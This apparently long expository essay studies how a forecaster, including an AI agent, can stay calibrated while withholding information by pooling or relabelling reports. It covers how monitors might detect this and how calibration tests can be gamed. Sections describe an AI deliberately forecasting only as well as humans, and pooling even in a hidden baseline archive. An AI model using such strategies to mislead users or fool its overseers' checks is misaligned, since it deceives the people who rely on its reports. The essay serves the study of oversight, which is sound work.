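When $\lambda = 1$, shoppers buy half of the labelled products. Buying only some of them is rational because shoppers are indifferent when a product has exactly a 50% chance of being good. The seller then sells a quarter of its stock. When $\lambda = 2$, shoppers can buy every labelled product, and the seller sells half its stock, the most Bayesian persuasion allows. The harsher penalty doubles the seller's sales, but shoppers still gain nothing on average, because half the products they buy are bad. Guo and Shmaya prove that in almost all games of this kind, a high enough penalty lets the sender get as close as it likes to the persuasion payoff.

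Guo and Shmaya also tested a real claim by the property website Redfin, which defines a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they followed in Cook County, Illinois, in 2018, 53.1% had an accepted offer in time, a shortfall much too large to be due to chance. They show that exaggeration can be the seller's best policy if the penalty for small errors is very light, because buyers then expect the exaggeration and discount it. This could explain the Redfin result, but so could a poor algorithm.

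What the penalty applies to matters more than its size. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who is penalized for misstating its own information and who comes close to telling the truth as the penalty grows. This penalty would apply each time the umbrella stall reported 60% on a 20% day. But a calibration record doesn't contain the stall's belief, so it can justify a penalty only for a gap between the report and the observed frequency. Pooling keeps that gap at zero.

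### What calibration does guarantee

The test still limits what the sender can do. The stall can't keep reporting 60% unless it rains on about 60% of the days when it does, and it can't keep reporting 90% at all. A receiver can treat the stall's numbers as long-run frequencies without knowing how the stall produced them.

Calibration also gives a guarantee about decisions. Jain and Perchet show that a receiver who acts on calibrated reports has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that no fixed action would have done better on the days with a given report than the one the receiver chose. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, explain that forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them, whatever their goals, could have gained by consistently swapping one action for another. The same forecasts therefore serve both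 cautious and reckless users, which is a good reason to value calibration. Checking the guarantee on a finite record again requires grouping similar reports, so Bairaktari and colleagues have users round the reports before acting.

But regret compares different ways of using the same reports, so it doesn't measure how much decisions would have improved with better reports. Bairaktari and colleagues describe someone who receives calibrated rain forecasts of 20% and 80% equally often, carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50%, and so makes the right choice on 80% of days. The same person would be right on only 60% of days with the coarse forecaster's reports of 60% and 40%, and on 50% with a constant report of 50%, but would have no regret in any of the three cases.

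At worst, the receiver gains nothing from calibrated reports. A judge who acquits all 100 defendants is right about 70 of them. After the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly convicts 30, wrongly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right about 70. A perfect investigation would have made her right about all 100. The stall's customers also gain nothing, because they rent only when renting is just worth the price. Honest reports would have benefited them on the 50 days when the chance of rain was 80%. No regret means that a trusting receiver does at least as well as it could have done without the forecasts, and in both examples the sender leaves the receiver with exactly that minimum.

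Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration is equivalent to no regret for all bounded utility functions. They also identify a stronger guarantee, under which a receiver loses nothing by ignoring a second forecaster. This requires the first forecaster to be calibrated and to use the distinctions that the second draws between cases. Here, the relevant second forecaster is the sender as it would report if it were honest, and nobody else has seen those reports.

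Jain and Perchet consider a receiver who learns by trial and error, ignoring a report's face value and choosing whatever action has worked best after that report in the past. The sender can still get at least the persuasion payoff against this receiver, and sometimes more. In their example, the sender uses a "low" and a "high" report honestly for the first half of the game and then swaps their meanings. The receiver's averages adjust slowly, so the sender's average payoff rises to about 2.5, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test. A monitor could discover the swap by checking each half of the record separately, because the event follows "low" 20% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second. This check would not reveal steady pooling, which looks the same in both halves.

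### What the result depends on

Jain and Perchet assume that the process behind the outcomes is stationary and ergodic. Roughly, this means that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time and any one long record is representative of it. Without this assumption, the true probabilities may never settle into a stable pattern, so there may be no fixed persuasion problem to compare the game with. The sender's best strategy for an arbitrary process is still an open question. But for any process, a sender with a finite set of reports is calibrated if and only if the average true probability behind each report it keeps using approaches the report itself. The sender can therefore still pool different probabilities under one report, so it isn't forced to be honest even when the process changes over time.

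The sender must also know the true probabilities, or its pools will have the wrong proportions. But when its errors are moderate, pooling can make it look better calibrated than honest reporting would. Suppose a sender believes that the chances of rain are 80% and 20% when they are really 70% and 30%. Its honest reports would be wrong by 10 percentage points. If it pools them into reports of 60% and 40%, it rains on 56.7% and 43.3% of those days, and the error is only 3.3 points. The sender also doesn't need to know the probabilities from the start. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for a sender to learn from past data how to influence a single receiver. The sender does about as well as a fully informed one limited to the same set of prediction rules. Even a sender that knows nothing can pass a calibration test, but Jain and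 Perchet find that knowledge lets a sender gain more from misreporting. If this carries over to AI systems, better forecasters will be able to mislead more while staying calibrated.

The theorem also assumes an infinitely long record. After one day, an honest report of 80% misses the outcome by 20 or 80 points, so a fair test has to be lenient at first, which lets some real miscalibration through. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies how a sender would use a fixed allowance for error. If the sender's payoff depends only on how the receiver responds, its best policy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and stay calibrated in between. With an average allowance of two percentage points, the umbrella stall could report 60% on 80 days out of 100 instead of 75. Feng and Tang note that neural networks often show similar errors at the two extremes, so this pattern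 is weak evidence of a motive. They also find that allowing some error can leave the receiver better off than requiring perfect calibration, because it changes which reports the sender prefers.

On a short record, a forecaster can even score better by pooling than by reporting honestly. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example with two events whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. Under several common measures of calibration error, a forecaster who reports these probabilities has a higher expected error than one who reports 50% both times. If the measure is the average gap between reports and observed frequencies, the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.375 and the other's is 0.1875.

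Jain and Perchet also require the penalty for failing the test to be more than $1+\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the sender's largest payoffs, measured by combining its payoffs across the possible outcomes. If the umbrella stall earns 1 from each day's rentals, the penalty for each day of failure must be more than about 3.4. The proof needs a penalty of this size, though a smaller one might work in practice. If the penalty is too low, the sender may prefer to exaggerate openly and accept the failures, especially if one decision is worth more to it than its future credibility. Open exaggeration shows up in the record once enough outcomes are known. A severe penalty removes the incentive to exaggerate openly, but a sender who wants to mislead can still pool, and the calibration record will then look the same as an honest one.

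## Does tracking resolution reveal withheld information?

Pooling leaves calibration intact but lowers resolution. In the 80%/20% climate, the coarse forecaster has a resolution of 0.01, whereas honest reports would have had 0.09. A monitor who knew both numbers could tell that the forecaster was withholding information. But the monitor can calculate only the first number from the record and has to estimate the second some other way.

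### Relabelling and pooling

A forecaster can exaggerate without losing any resolution. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, describes a forecaster who knows that the chance of an event is 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster reports the first five values honestly but says 100% whenever the chance is 55%. The base rate is 30%, so the uncertainty is 0.21. The false reports leave the resolution at 0.029 but cause a calibration error of 0.034. The Brier score is therefore 0.215, slightly worse than the 0.21 for saying 30% every time. But a user who learns from the record to read "100%" as 55% gets a score of 0.181, the same as with honest reports.

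This is *relabelling*. Each belief still has its own report, and only the number is wrong. The size of the error doesn't affect resolution. A forecaster who always said 20% for 80% and 80% for 20% would have a terrible Brier score of 0.52, but recalibration would fix it. Relabelling does harm resolution if the new label is already in use. Suppose Siegert's forecaster also forecast some certain events, and honestly gave them 100%. Those events and the 55% events would then have the same report, and users couldn't tell them apart.

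Bickel and colleagues find that recalibration would have made even The Weather Channel's eight- and nine-day forecasts better than the base rate. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that such estimates are too optimistic, though the bias is probably small with hundreds of thousands of forecasts.

Recalibration can't undo pooling. Bröcker gives a formula for the loss, which for the Brier score is

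$$\text{resolution}_{\text{pooled}} = \text{resolution}_{\text{honest}} - \text{average of } (f-b)^2$$

Here $b$ is the event probability that an honest, well-informed forecaster would have reported on a given day, and $f$ is the event's frequency across all days that share the pooled report. For the coarse forecaster, $b$ and $f$ differ by 0.2 on two-thirds of days and by 0.4 on the rest. The average squared difference is 0.08, which accounts for the fall from 0.09 to 0.01. The record contains $f$ but not $b$. Bröcker also proves that no forecast constructed from the original reports alone has a better expected score than the recalibrated reports, so a cleverer correction wouldn't help either.

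### Innocent reasons for low resolution

An honest forecaster who knew less would also have a resolution of 0.01, and a well-informed one might too if the questions were harder or the events rarer. Rarer events matter because resolution cannot exceed the uncertainty term, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. If the base rate $\bar{y}$ falls from 50% to 10%, the highest possible resolution falls from 0.25 to 0.09, even for someone who foresees every outcome.

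Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the reports explain. This corrects for the base rate, but not for other things that make a question hard. Bickel and colleagues calculated this share for the National Weather Service's next-day rain forecasts in the warm season, and it ranged from 0.26 in the Southwest to 0.41 in the Northwest. Rain is presumably harder to predict in the Southwest, so the lower share there isn't evidence that the Weather Service withheld information.

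Rounding is a mild form of pooling and loses little resolution. If a forecaster's beliefs are spread evenly between 35% and 45% and it reports them all as 40%, resolution on those questions falls by only about 0.0008. Bickel and colleagues did find some information in finer distinctions. CustomWeather gave its forecasts in steps of one percentage point, and in most cases it rained more often at each step than at the one below. Still, a large shortfall in resolution needs an explanation other than rounding.

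A forecaster with high resolution consistently separates wet days from dry ones. If it can't influence the weather, it can only keep doing this by knowing something about the weather, so the resolution of a long record shows the minimum it knew. This doesn't hold for an agent that controls the outcome, which can produce whatever resolution it likes. A monitor has to look outside the record to find out whether the forecaster knew more than the minimum.

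### Looking for a benchmark

Alexander points out that even a perfect forecasting record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so we can only compare forecasters with one another.

The easiest comparison is with the agent's own past resolution. If it once had a resolution of 0.09 on similar questions, it can probably do as well again. But an agent that has pooled from the start has a consistent record of 0.01, so this comparison won't reveal the pooling. Past results also understate the ability of an agent that has improved. A developer could release a series of models, each knowing more than the last but revealing no more, and the resolution would stay flat.

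To get results sooner, a monitor might test the agent on past events, whose outcomes are already known. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain why such tests make forecasters look too good. The model may have seen the answer in training, or a search engine may return a page with the wrong date. Sometimes the model can even deduce the answer from when the question is asked. Suppose a test in 2025 includes an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. The answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a yes could not yet have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues estimate that timing revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another. If a monitor uses a test like this as its benchmark, an honest agent's real forecasts will fall short of it,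 and the agent will seem to be withholding information.

Comparing the agent with rival forecasters avoids this problem if they all answer the same live questions. The questions must be the same because average scores may not be comparable across different sets of cases, as Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) note in *Verification*. A rival's higher resolution shows that someone could have forecast better, but the agent may not have been able to. The rival may have had better data, as the Weather Service perhaps did when it outscored The Weather Channel.

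With AI systems, a monitor can remove that excuse by giving a second model the same documents, tools and time. The two may still differ in ability. A weaker second model sets the benchmark too low, and a stronger one makes an honest agent look suspicious. A copy of the agent has the same ability but probably also the same reasons to pool. Different models are also not fully independent. Paleka and colleagues warn that many benchmark questions come from public forecasting sites, so a model may repeat the human forecasts it finds there. Comparing the agent with several models that all copy the same market price is no better than comparing it with one of them.

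The best comparison for an agent's reports is the same agent's answers to the same questions, given at the same time, when nothing depends on them. Suppose the umbrella stall's forecasting system also sends a daily forecast to an archive that no customer reads. The customer forecasts have a resolution of 0.03, and the archive forecasts have 0.09. Both cover the same days, so harder weather can't explain the gap. Neither can a lack of information, if the system had the same data and computing time for both. Such a gap is therefore strong evidence of withholding. The absence of a gap is only weak evidence of honesty, because the comparison fails if the system pools in the archive too, which it has an incentive to do if it has learned the archive's purpose.

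### Does a rival's forecast add anything?

Two forecasters can have the same resolution and know different things, so comparing their resolutions may not reveal what one of them has left out. A better test uses both forecasters' reports together. For example, we can take all the days on which the agent reported a 60% chance of rain and group them by what a rival reported. If the agent has already used everything the rival knows, it should rain on about 60% of the days in every group. An agent that passes this test for all its reports is *cross-calibrated*.

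Here is the test applied to 600 days of the coarse forecaster's reports, with the truthful forecaster as the rival:

| Coarse report | Rival's report | Days | Rainy days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 60% | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 40% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 40% | 20% | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The coarse forecaster passes the ordinary calibration test, but in every row of this table it is wrong and the rival is right. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) notes that passing the stricter test also guarantees ordinary calibration.

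The economists Feinberg and Stewart proposed the test in 2008. They proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run whatever a rival does, but this can take a very large number of forecasts. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a forecaster who always knew the true probability and a rival who knew only part of what determined it. They sorted each forecast into one of five ranges, giving 25 possible pairs. To pass, the forecaster's stated range had to contain the observed frequency for every pair that occurred. The informed forecaster passed only 11% of the time with 10,000 forecasts and 85% of the time with a million.

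The trouble comes from pairs that occur only a few times, because chance can easily push their frequencies out of range. Strähl and Ziegel develop statistical tests that make better use of limited data, and a monitor can also use fewer groups. A monitor can detect heavy pooling quickly. In the first two rows of the table, the shares of rainy days differ by 60 percentage points. If the rival's forecast added nothing, chance would typically produce a difference of about 6.

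An agent that fails the test has left out information the rival had, but the agent may never have had that information. The monitor could address this by showing the agent the rival's forecast before it reports. If the agent still ignores the information, it is either unable or unwilling to use it. The monitor can find out which by checking whether the agent uses such forecasts when it has nothing to gain by misreporting. But showing the forecast also makes the test easy to pass, because if the rival is calibrated, the agent only has to copy its forecast.

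### An agent that knows more than everyone else

Suppose an agent has an instrument that shows whether the chance of rain is 95% or 5%. Every other forecaster looks only at yesterday's weather and reports 80% or 20%. If the agent reports the same numbers as the others, its resolution is 0.09, compared with about 0.20 if it reported honestly. It is still calibrated, it matches the best of the other forecasters, and their forecasts add no information to its own. Yet on one day in six its forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, for example 80% when it knows the chance is 5%.

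Until recently, a monitor could reasonably have ignored this possibility for AI forecasts of world events, because the best human forecasters were much better than AI systems. Metaculus's FutureEval contests score a yes-or-no question as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The professionals' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025 was equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 61% when the other team gives it 50%. An AI system that matched the professionals then would have been far ahead of other AI systems, and a monitor would have had little reason to suspect that it could do better still.

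The lead had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026, and Wilson's summer figure of 0.26 is comparable to the difference between 50.1% and 50%. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The result is also compatible with a true lead of about six points for either side, so it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Individual professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking, but the number in the top ten fell from nine in the spring to six.

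The result also depends on which bots are included. A team of the ten best bots nearly tied the professionals, while a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points. The larger team would therefore be far too low a benchmark for a monitor to use. Even an exact tie wouldn't mean that the two sides had equal resolution, because these scores reward both calibration and resolution.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar tie on another benchmark. Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable there from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It writes that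 language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, although it admits that the sample is small.

Even if Good Judgment is right, humans' lead is now too narrow for their performance to serve as an upper limit. An AI system that performs as well as the professionals could be doing its best, or it could know considerably more and deliberately forecast only as well as they do. There is no sign that the FutureEval bots do this, and their makers have good reason to want high scores. Comparison with humans can still expose an agent that does much worse than people on questions where it has the same information, but we can no longer be reassured when an agent does equally well.

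### When resolution falls

A sudden fall in resolution is more informative than a low level, because the earlier record shows what the agent could do. Before suspecting the agent, though, a monitor has to check whether the questions have changed. Suppose the agent and a comparison model answer the same questions for two quarters, with these results:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
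| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Agent's resolution | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| Agent's share of uncertainty | 40% | 25% |
| Comparison model's resolution | 0.075 | 0.036 |
| Comparison model's share | 30% | 22.5% |

The agent's resolution has fallen by 0.060, partly because the events have become rarer. If the agent had still explained 40% of the uncertainty, its resolution would have been 0.064, so the change in base rate accounts for 0.036 of the fall. The share of uncertainty explained by the comparison model has dropped by a quarter, which suggests that the questions have become harder in other ways too. If the agent's share had also dropped by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, its resolution would have been 0.048. That leaves a shortfall of 0.008.

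A shortfall of 0.008 could easily be luck if it comes from only 250 forecasts. In Siegert's example, estimates of resolution from that many forecasts typically vary by about 0.008 from one sample to the next. With 10,000 forecasts a quarter, the typical variation would be only about 0.001, so the shortfall would need another explanation. The adjustment assumes that harder questions affect both models proportionally, which may be wrong if the models rely on different kinds of information.

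Short records have another problem, which is that they usually exaggerate resolution. Someone who picks at random among ten possible reports has no resolution. But over 200 questions with a base rate of 50%, the estimate will average about 0.011, because by luck the event will happen more often after some reports than after others. If $f_k$ is the true frequency behind each report and $N$ is the number of forecasts, the average error in the estimate is roughly

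$$\frac{\sum_k f_k(1-f_k) \;-\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}{N}$$

In Siegert's example, with six reports and 250 forecasts, the estimates were on average 0.0032 too high, against a true value of 0.029. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, point out that estimates can also be too low. If an agent uses only two reports, with true frequencies of 5% and 95%, the sum (0.095) is smaller than the uncertainty (0.25), so the estimate is slightly too low. Ferro and Fricker show that no method can remove the bias entirely, but their correction, which subtracts an estimate of the bias, reduced it to about a tenth of its size in Siegert's example.

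The bias matters most when the two periods differ in length. Suppose an honest agent uses ten evenly spaced reports from 5% to 95% equally often, and a monitor compares its latest 200 forecasts with the 5,000 before them. The bias adds about 0.007 to the recent estimate and almost nothing to the older one, so it could hide a real fall of that size.

If a clear shortfall remains after these corrections, the agent's reports have become less informative than its record suggests they should be. The developer may have updated the model, a search tool may have stopped working, or the agent may have received new instructions to round its answers. An AI developer can often rerun an earlier version of the agent. If the old version, with the same tools and information, still does well on the new questions, the questions did not cause the shortfall, and the new version has either lost some ability or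 is withholding something. Baseline reports can help distinguish these possibilities, because a version whose baseline resolution has held up still has the information.

Looking for a fall in resolution won't catch an agent that has withheld information from the beginning, but a rise might. If a developer changes what the agent stands to gain from its forecasts, and its resolution jumps at once while the model, its tools and the difficulty of the questions stay the same, the earlier reports must have left out information the agent could have given. The size of the jump shows roughly how much.

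## Can the calibration test itself be gamed?

The coarse forecaster and the umbrella stall knew the true chances of rain, so they could stay calibrated by pooling. But a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass a calibration test, and over a finite number of forecasts, one who misreports to improve its record can do better than an honest one.

### Why honest forecasts should be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must expect its honest reports to be calibrated in the long run. The forecaster expects the difference between outcome and report to be zero on average, given everything it knows when it makes the report. The sum of these differences therefore behaves like the total winnings from a series of fair bets. Over $n$ days it typically grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the average per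 day shrinks towards zero.

The theorem also covers any selection of days, as long as each day is selected before its outcome is known. This makes the test much harder to fool. In the 80%/20% climate, a monitor could look only at days that follow rain. It rains on 80% of them, but the coarse forecaster's reports for those days average only 53%, so a monitor who thinks of this selection will catch the pooling. Dawid notes that forecasters who "cheat" may look somewhat better calibrated, but that cheating won't make them calibrated on every selection.

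The theorem is about what forecasters expect, and they may be wrong. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are consistent, and the person expects a perfect record, but some of the forecasts will soon turn out to be wrong. An agent will pass the calibration test if its beliefs are correct and it reports them, but we learn little from a pass unless agents without correct beliefs fail.

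### How to pass without knowing anything

In an ordinary climate, an ignorant forecaster can pass by learning the base rate as it goes. Dawid's example is a forecaster who has seen $r$ rainy days out of $n$ and reports

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

After 30 rainy days in 100, this gives 30.4%. If the overall frequency of rain settles at some value, the reports settle at the same value and are calibrated, even if the forecaster has missed a pattern in the weather.

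However, the frequency might never settle down. In the worst case, the forecaster faces an opponent, called Nature in this literature, who works out the day's report before choosing the weather. Nature can make it rain whenever the report is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Reports below 50% are then always too low, and all others too high, by at least 50 percentage points. No fixed rule for choosing reports can avoid these errors.

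Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that the forecaster can escape by choosing its reports partly at random. Nature may know the forecaster's method and its whole record, but can't predict today's random draw. Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof:

1. Treat forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. Nature picks the weather, the forecaster picks reports from a list such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and the forecaster loses an amount equal to its calibration error.
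2. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and report it, rounded to the nearest value on the list. This is honest forecasting, so the calibration error would be small on a long record.
3. In a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, and both may randomise, it makes no difference who announces a strategy first. This is John von Neumann's minimax theorem.
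4. The forecaster therefore has a single randomised strategy that keeps its expected error just as small against any weather, without knowing what Nature will do.

The proof doesn't specify the strategy, but a simple one uses only the forecaster's own record. Suppose it rained on 45 of the 100 days when the forecaster reported 40%, which is 5 too many, and on 40 of the 100 days when the forecaster reported 50%, which is 10 too few. The forecaster now reports 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. Rain would worsen the record of the 40% report and improve that of the 50% report, and a dry day would do the opposite. Because the report with the larger error gets the smaller probability, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather. If some report has no error, the forecaster can use that one. Otherwise, there is always a pair of neighbouring reports with too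 much rain after the lower one and too little after the higher one. This is because it can't rain too rarely after a report of 0% or too often after a report of 100%, so the errors must change direction somewhere in between.

When reports are in steps of 10 percentage points, the survey's argument needs a record much longer than 1,000 days. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that against such an opponent the error of randomised strategies generally can't shrink faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ days, so halving it takes four times as long. An AI system that makes thousands of forecasts could still pass in this way, so a pass doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

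### The search for a harder test

A natural response is to use Dawid's selections. Foster and Vohra describe weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet days, and a forecaster who always says 50%. This forecaster is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately, but still says 50% after two dry days, when it always rains. A monitor could add a check for this pattern, then for the next one, and so on.

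Even an endless list of such checks can be gamed. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2003 that for any list of selection rules, including the list of every rule that a computer could apply, some randomised method eventually passes them all on any sequence of weather. Gamed forecasts do become more useful as the monitor checks more patterns. To pass a check on days after rain in the 80%/20% climate, for example, a forecaster has to report about 80% on those days, so it must in effect learn the pattern. But the monitor still can't tell from a pass whether the forecaster has any information of its own.

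Sandroni also proved a more general result, which covers tests unrelated to calibration. If a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass it with probability 95%, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows nothing can also pass with probability 95%. A one-day test shows why. The test can't fail a forecast of a 50% chance of rain for either rain or dry weather, since either rule would fail an honest expert half the time when the true chance is 50%. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by saying 50%. Longer tests require a more elaborate strategy, but they must still be lenient because they have to pass every possible expert. Keeping the test secret doesn't help in this theory, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from the tests it might face, and Foster and Vohra note that such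 a draw is itself a test of the same kind.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, avoid this problem by requiring more from the forecaster. Calibration tests check only the reports the forecaster actually made. In the new test, the forecaster must submit a complete theory before the first day, giving the chance of rain after every possible history. Even for 30 days, the theory must cover more than a billion possible sequences of wet and dry days.

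The tester starts with a fixed list of infinite sequences, chosen so that every possible opening run of weather begins at least one of them. Around each listed sequence, the tester marks a region containing all the sequences that match it for the first several days, using enough days that the forecaster's own theory gives the marked regions a very low total probability. The tester repeats this with ever lower limits on that probability, and rejects the theory if the actual weather falls inside a marked region every time. The true theory passes with probability one, because the total probability of its marked regions approaches zero. But the marked regions of different theories surround the same listed sequences, so they overlap. As a result, for any random method a forecaster uses to pick its theory, there are sequences of weather on which it is certain to fail.

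The guarantee is weak because a forecaster who can narrow the possibilities to a finite list of theories can still make failure very unlikely, whichever one is true. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. The original test also needs an infinite record, although a modified version can reject a theory after finitely many days, with a small chance of rejecting the true one.

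Asking for a complete theory is less absurd with software than with a person, because a monitor with a frozen copy of an AI model can ask what it would report after any history, including ones that never happened. The full test would still be impractical, but the monitor could use a few such questions to check whether the reports depend on evidence about the weather or on the forecaster's own record. The simple strategy above would be easy to recognise this way.

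A test may also be harder to game if manipulating it takes a lot of computation. Olszewski and Sandroni mention such a test, by Lance Fortnow and Vohra from 2007, that uses only the actual reports. How much protection this gives presumably depends on the forecaster's computing power.

### Would an ignorant forecaster accept the bet?

A tester can also offer forecasters a contract and see who accepts it, instead of testing their record. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) prove that this cannot screen out charlatans if an expert is just someone who already has beliefs about the outcome, because any contract that every expert is willing to accept is also acceptable to every charlatan. They get a better result by defining an expert as someone who can learn more after accepting.

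Their contract pays the forecaster a fixed fee. The forecaster names the outcome it thinks least likely and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. In their example, there are two possible outcomes and two possible models of the world, and each model gives a different outcome a probability of 3/4. Only an expert can run a pilot study, which points to the correct model with probability 3/4. A forecaster who thinks the models equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time without the study and 3/8 of the time with it.

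Suppose the fee is 3.6, the penalty is 8 and the study costs 0.5. The expert expects to gain $3.6 - 3 - 0.5 = 0.1$ and accepts. A charlatan with the same beliefs expects to lose 0.4 and declines. But a charlatan who is certain of one model expects to pay the penalty only a quarter of the time, for a gain of 1.6, and accepts. The contract therefore deters only charlatans who realise how little they know. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter them all, because a charlatan might hold any belief that makes an expert willing to accept.

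The method also assumes that the expert can study the question at a limited cost and cares only about its average payoff. To use it on an AI system, a monitor would need to offer something that the system's training leads it to pursue, and let it decline the offer. A system that knows the answer but gains more by hiding it might also decline, so a refusal wouldn't prove ignorance.

### When honesty scores worse than gaming

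An informed forecaster can also misreport later forecasts to offset earlier errors. Suppose it forecasts 100 tosses of a fair coin, then 20 events it knows will happen. It honestly gives each toss a 50% chance of heads, but only 40 come up heads. If it then honestly gives the certain events 100%, its 50% forecasts remain 10 percentage points too high. But if it gives the certain events 50% too, 60 of its 120 forecasts at 50% come true, and its measured calibration is perfect.

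| | Honest | Gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Report for the 20 certain events | 100% | 50% |
| Events after reports of 50% | 40 of 100 | 60 of 120 |
| Average gap between report and frequency | 8.3 points | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total Brier penalty | 25 | 30 |

The Brier score penalizes this trick. Each toss adds a penalty of 0.25 whether it lands heads or tails, so both forecasters get a total penalty of 25 on the tosses. The certain events add nothing to the honest forecaster's penalty, but they add 0.25 each, or 5 in all, to the other's. Earlier outcomes can't change this, because the Brier penalty for each event depends only on that event's report and outcome. Calibration error, however, is computed over all the events with the same report, so a false report about one event can hide bad luck on another.

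The honest forecaster was unlucky, since a fair coin misses 50 heads by ten or more in only about 6% of runs of 100 flips. But exactly 50 heads is also rare, at about 8%, so there is nearly always some error to correct. A monitor can detect the correction by checking the last 20 events separately. If the 50% reports were all honest, the chance that all 20 events would occur is about one in a million. More generally, a monitor can check the occasions when past events given the same probability had occurred less often than reported. Dawid's theorem implies that an honest, well-informed agent should be calibrated on those occasions too, whereas this agent would not be.

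### How untruthful are the usual measures?

A calibration measure is *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't expect a lower error by reporting anything else. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) shows that almost all existing measures are far from truthful. Its main example repeats a block of three events: a fair coin toss, an event that can't happen and an event that must happen. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%, but its 50% reports show some error because the tosses rarely split evenly. A strategic forecaster also reports 50% for the toss, then misreports one of the other two events. After heads it reports 50% for the impossible event, and after tails it reports 50% for the certain one. Its 50% reports in each block then cover one event that happens and one that doesn't, so they are perfectly calibrated.

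In such examples, the honest forecaster's total error over $T$ events grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ under several measures, while the strategic forecaster's is zero. One of these measures is smooth calibration error, which treats similar reports similarly. The honest forecaster's average error per event still shrinks, so it looks well calibrated over enough events. But under the standard measure, the average gap between reports and observed frequencies, an honest forecaster's average error may never shrink, even though another forecaster can achieve zero.

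*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* shows how an honest forecaster's average error can stay high. When the true probabilities can lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, an honest forecaster almost never repeats a report, so the observed frequency for each report is 0 or 1, at least 33 percentage points from the report itself. A forecaster who always says 50% has almost no error on a long record. Sorting reports into ten groups reduces the honest forecaster's error, but the error from luck is still about three times as large as that of the forecaster who always says 50%. The paper also proves that, for a broad family of measures, replacing every report with the average report never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

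These gaps occur even in ordinary sequences of events. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of $\log T$.

Proper scores such as the Brier score are truthful, but they don't measure calibration. An honest forecaster of fair coins always has an average Brier score of 0.25, so a monitor can't expect honest forecasting to bring the score to zero. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that computes smooth calibration error on a random half of the events and averages it over all possible selections. A strategic forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so it can't cancel them exactly. In the coin example, the honest forecaster's total gap falls from 10 events to about 5,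 and the gaming forecaster's rises from 0 to about 2. Gaming still produces the smaller gap here, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable one. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, modify the method so that a low error also guarantees little regret for users who act on the reports.

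### A truthful measure and an impossibility

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* goes further and constructs a measure under which no misreport has a lower expected error than the truth. It splits the reports at a cutoff $q$, adds up the differences between report and outcome on each side, squares the two totals and adds them:

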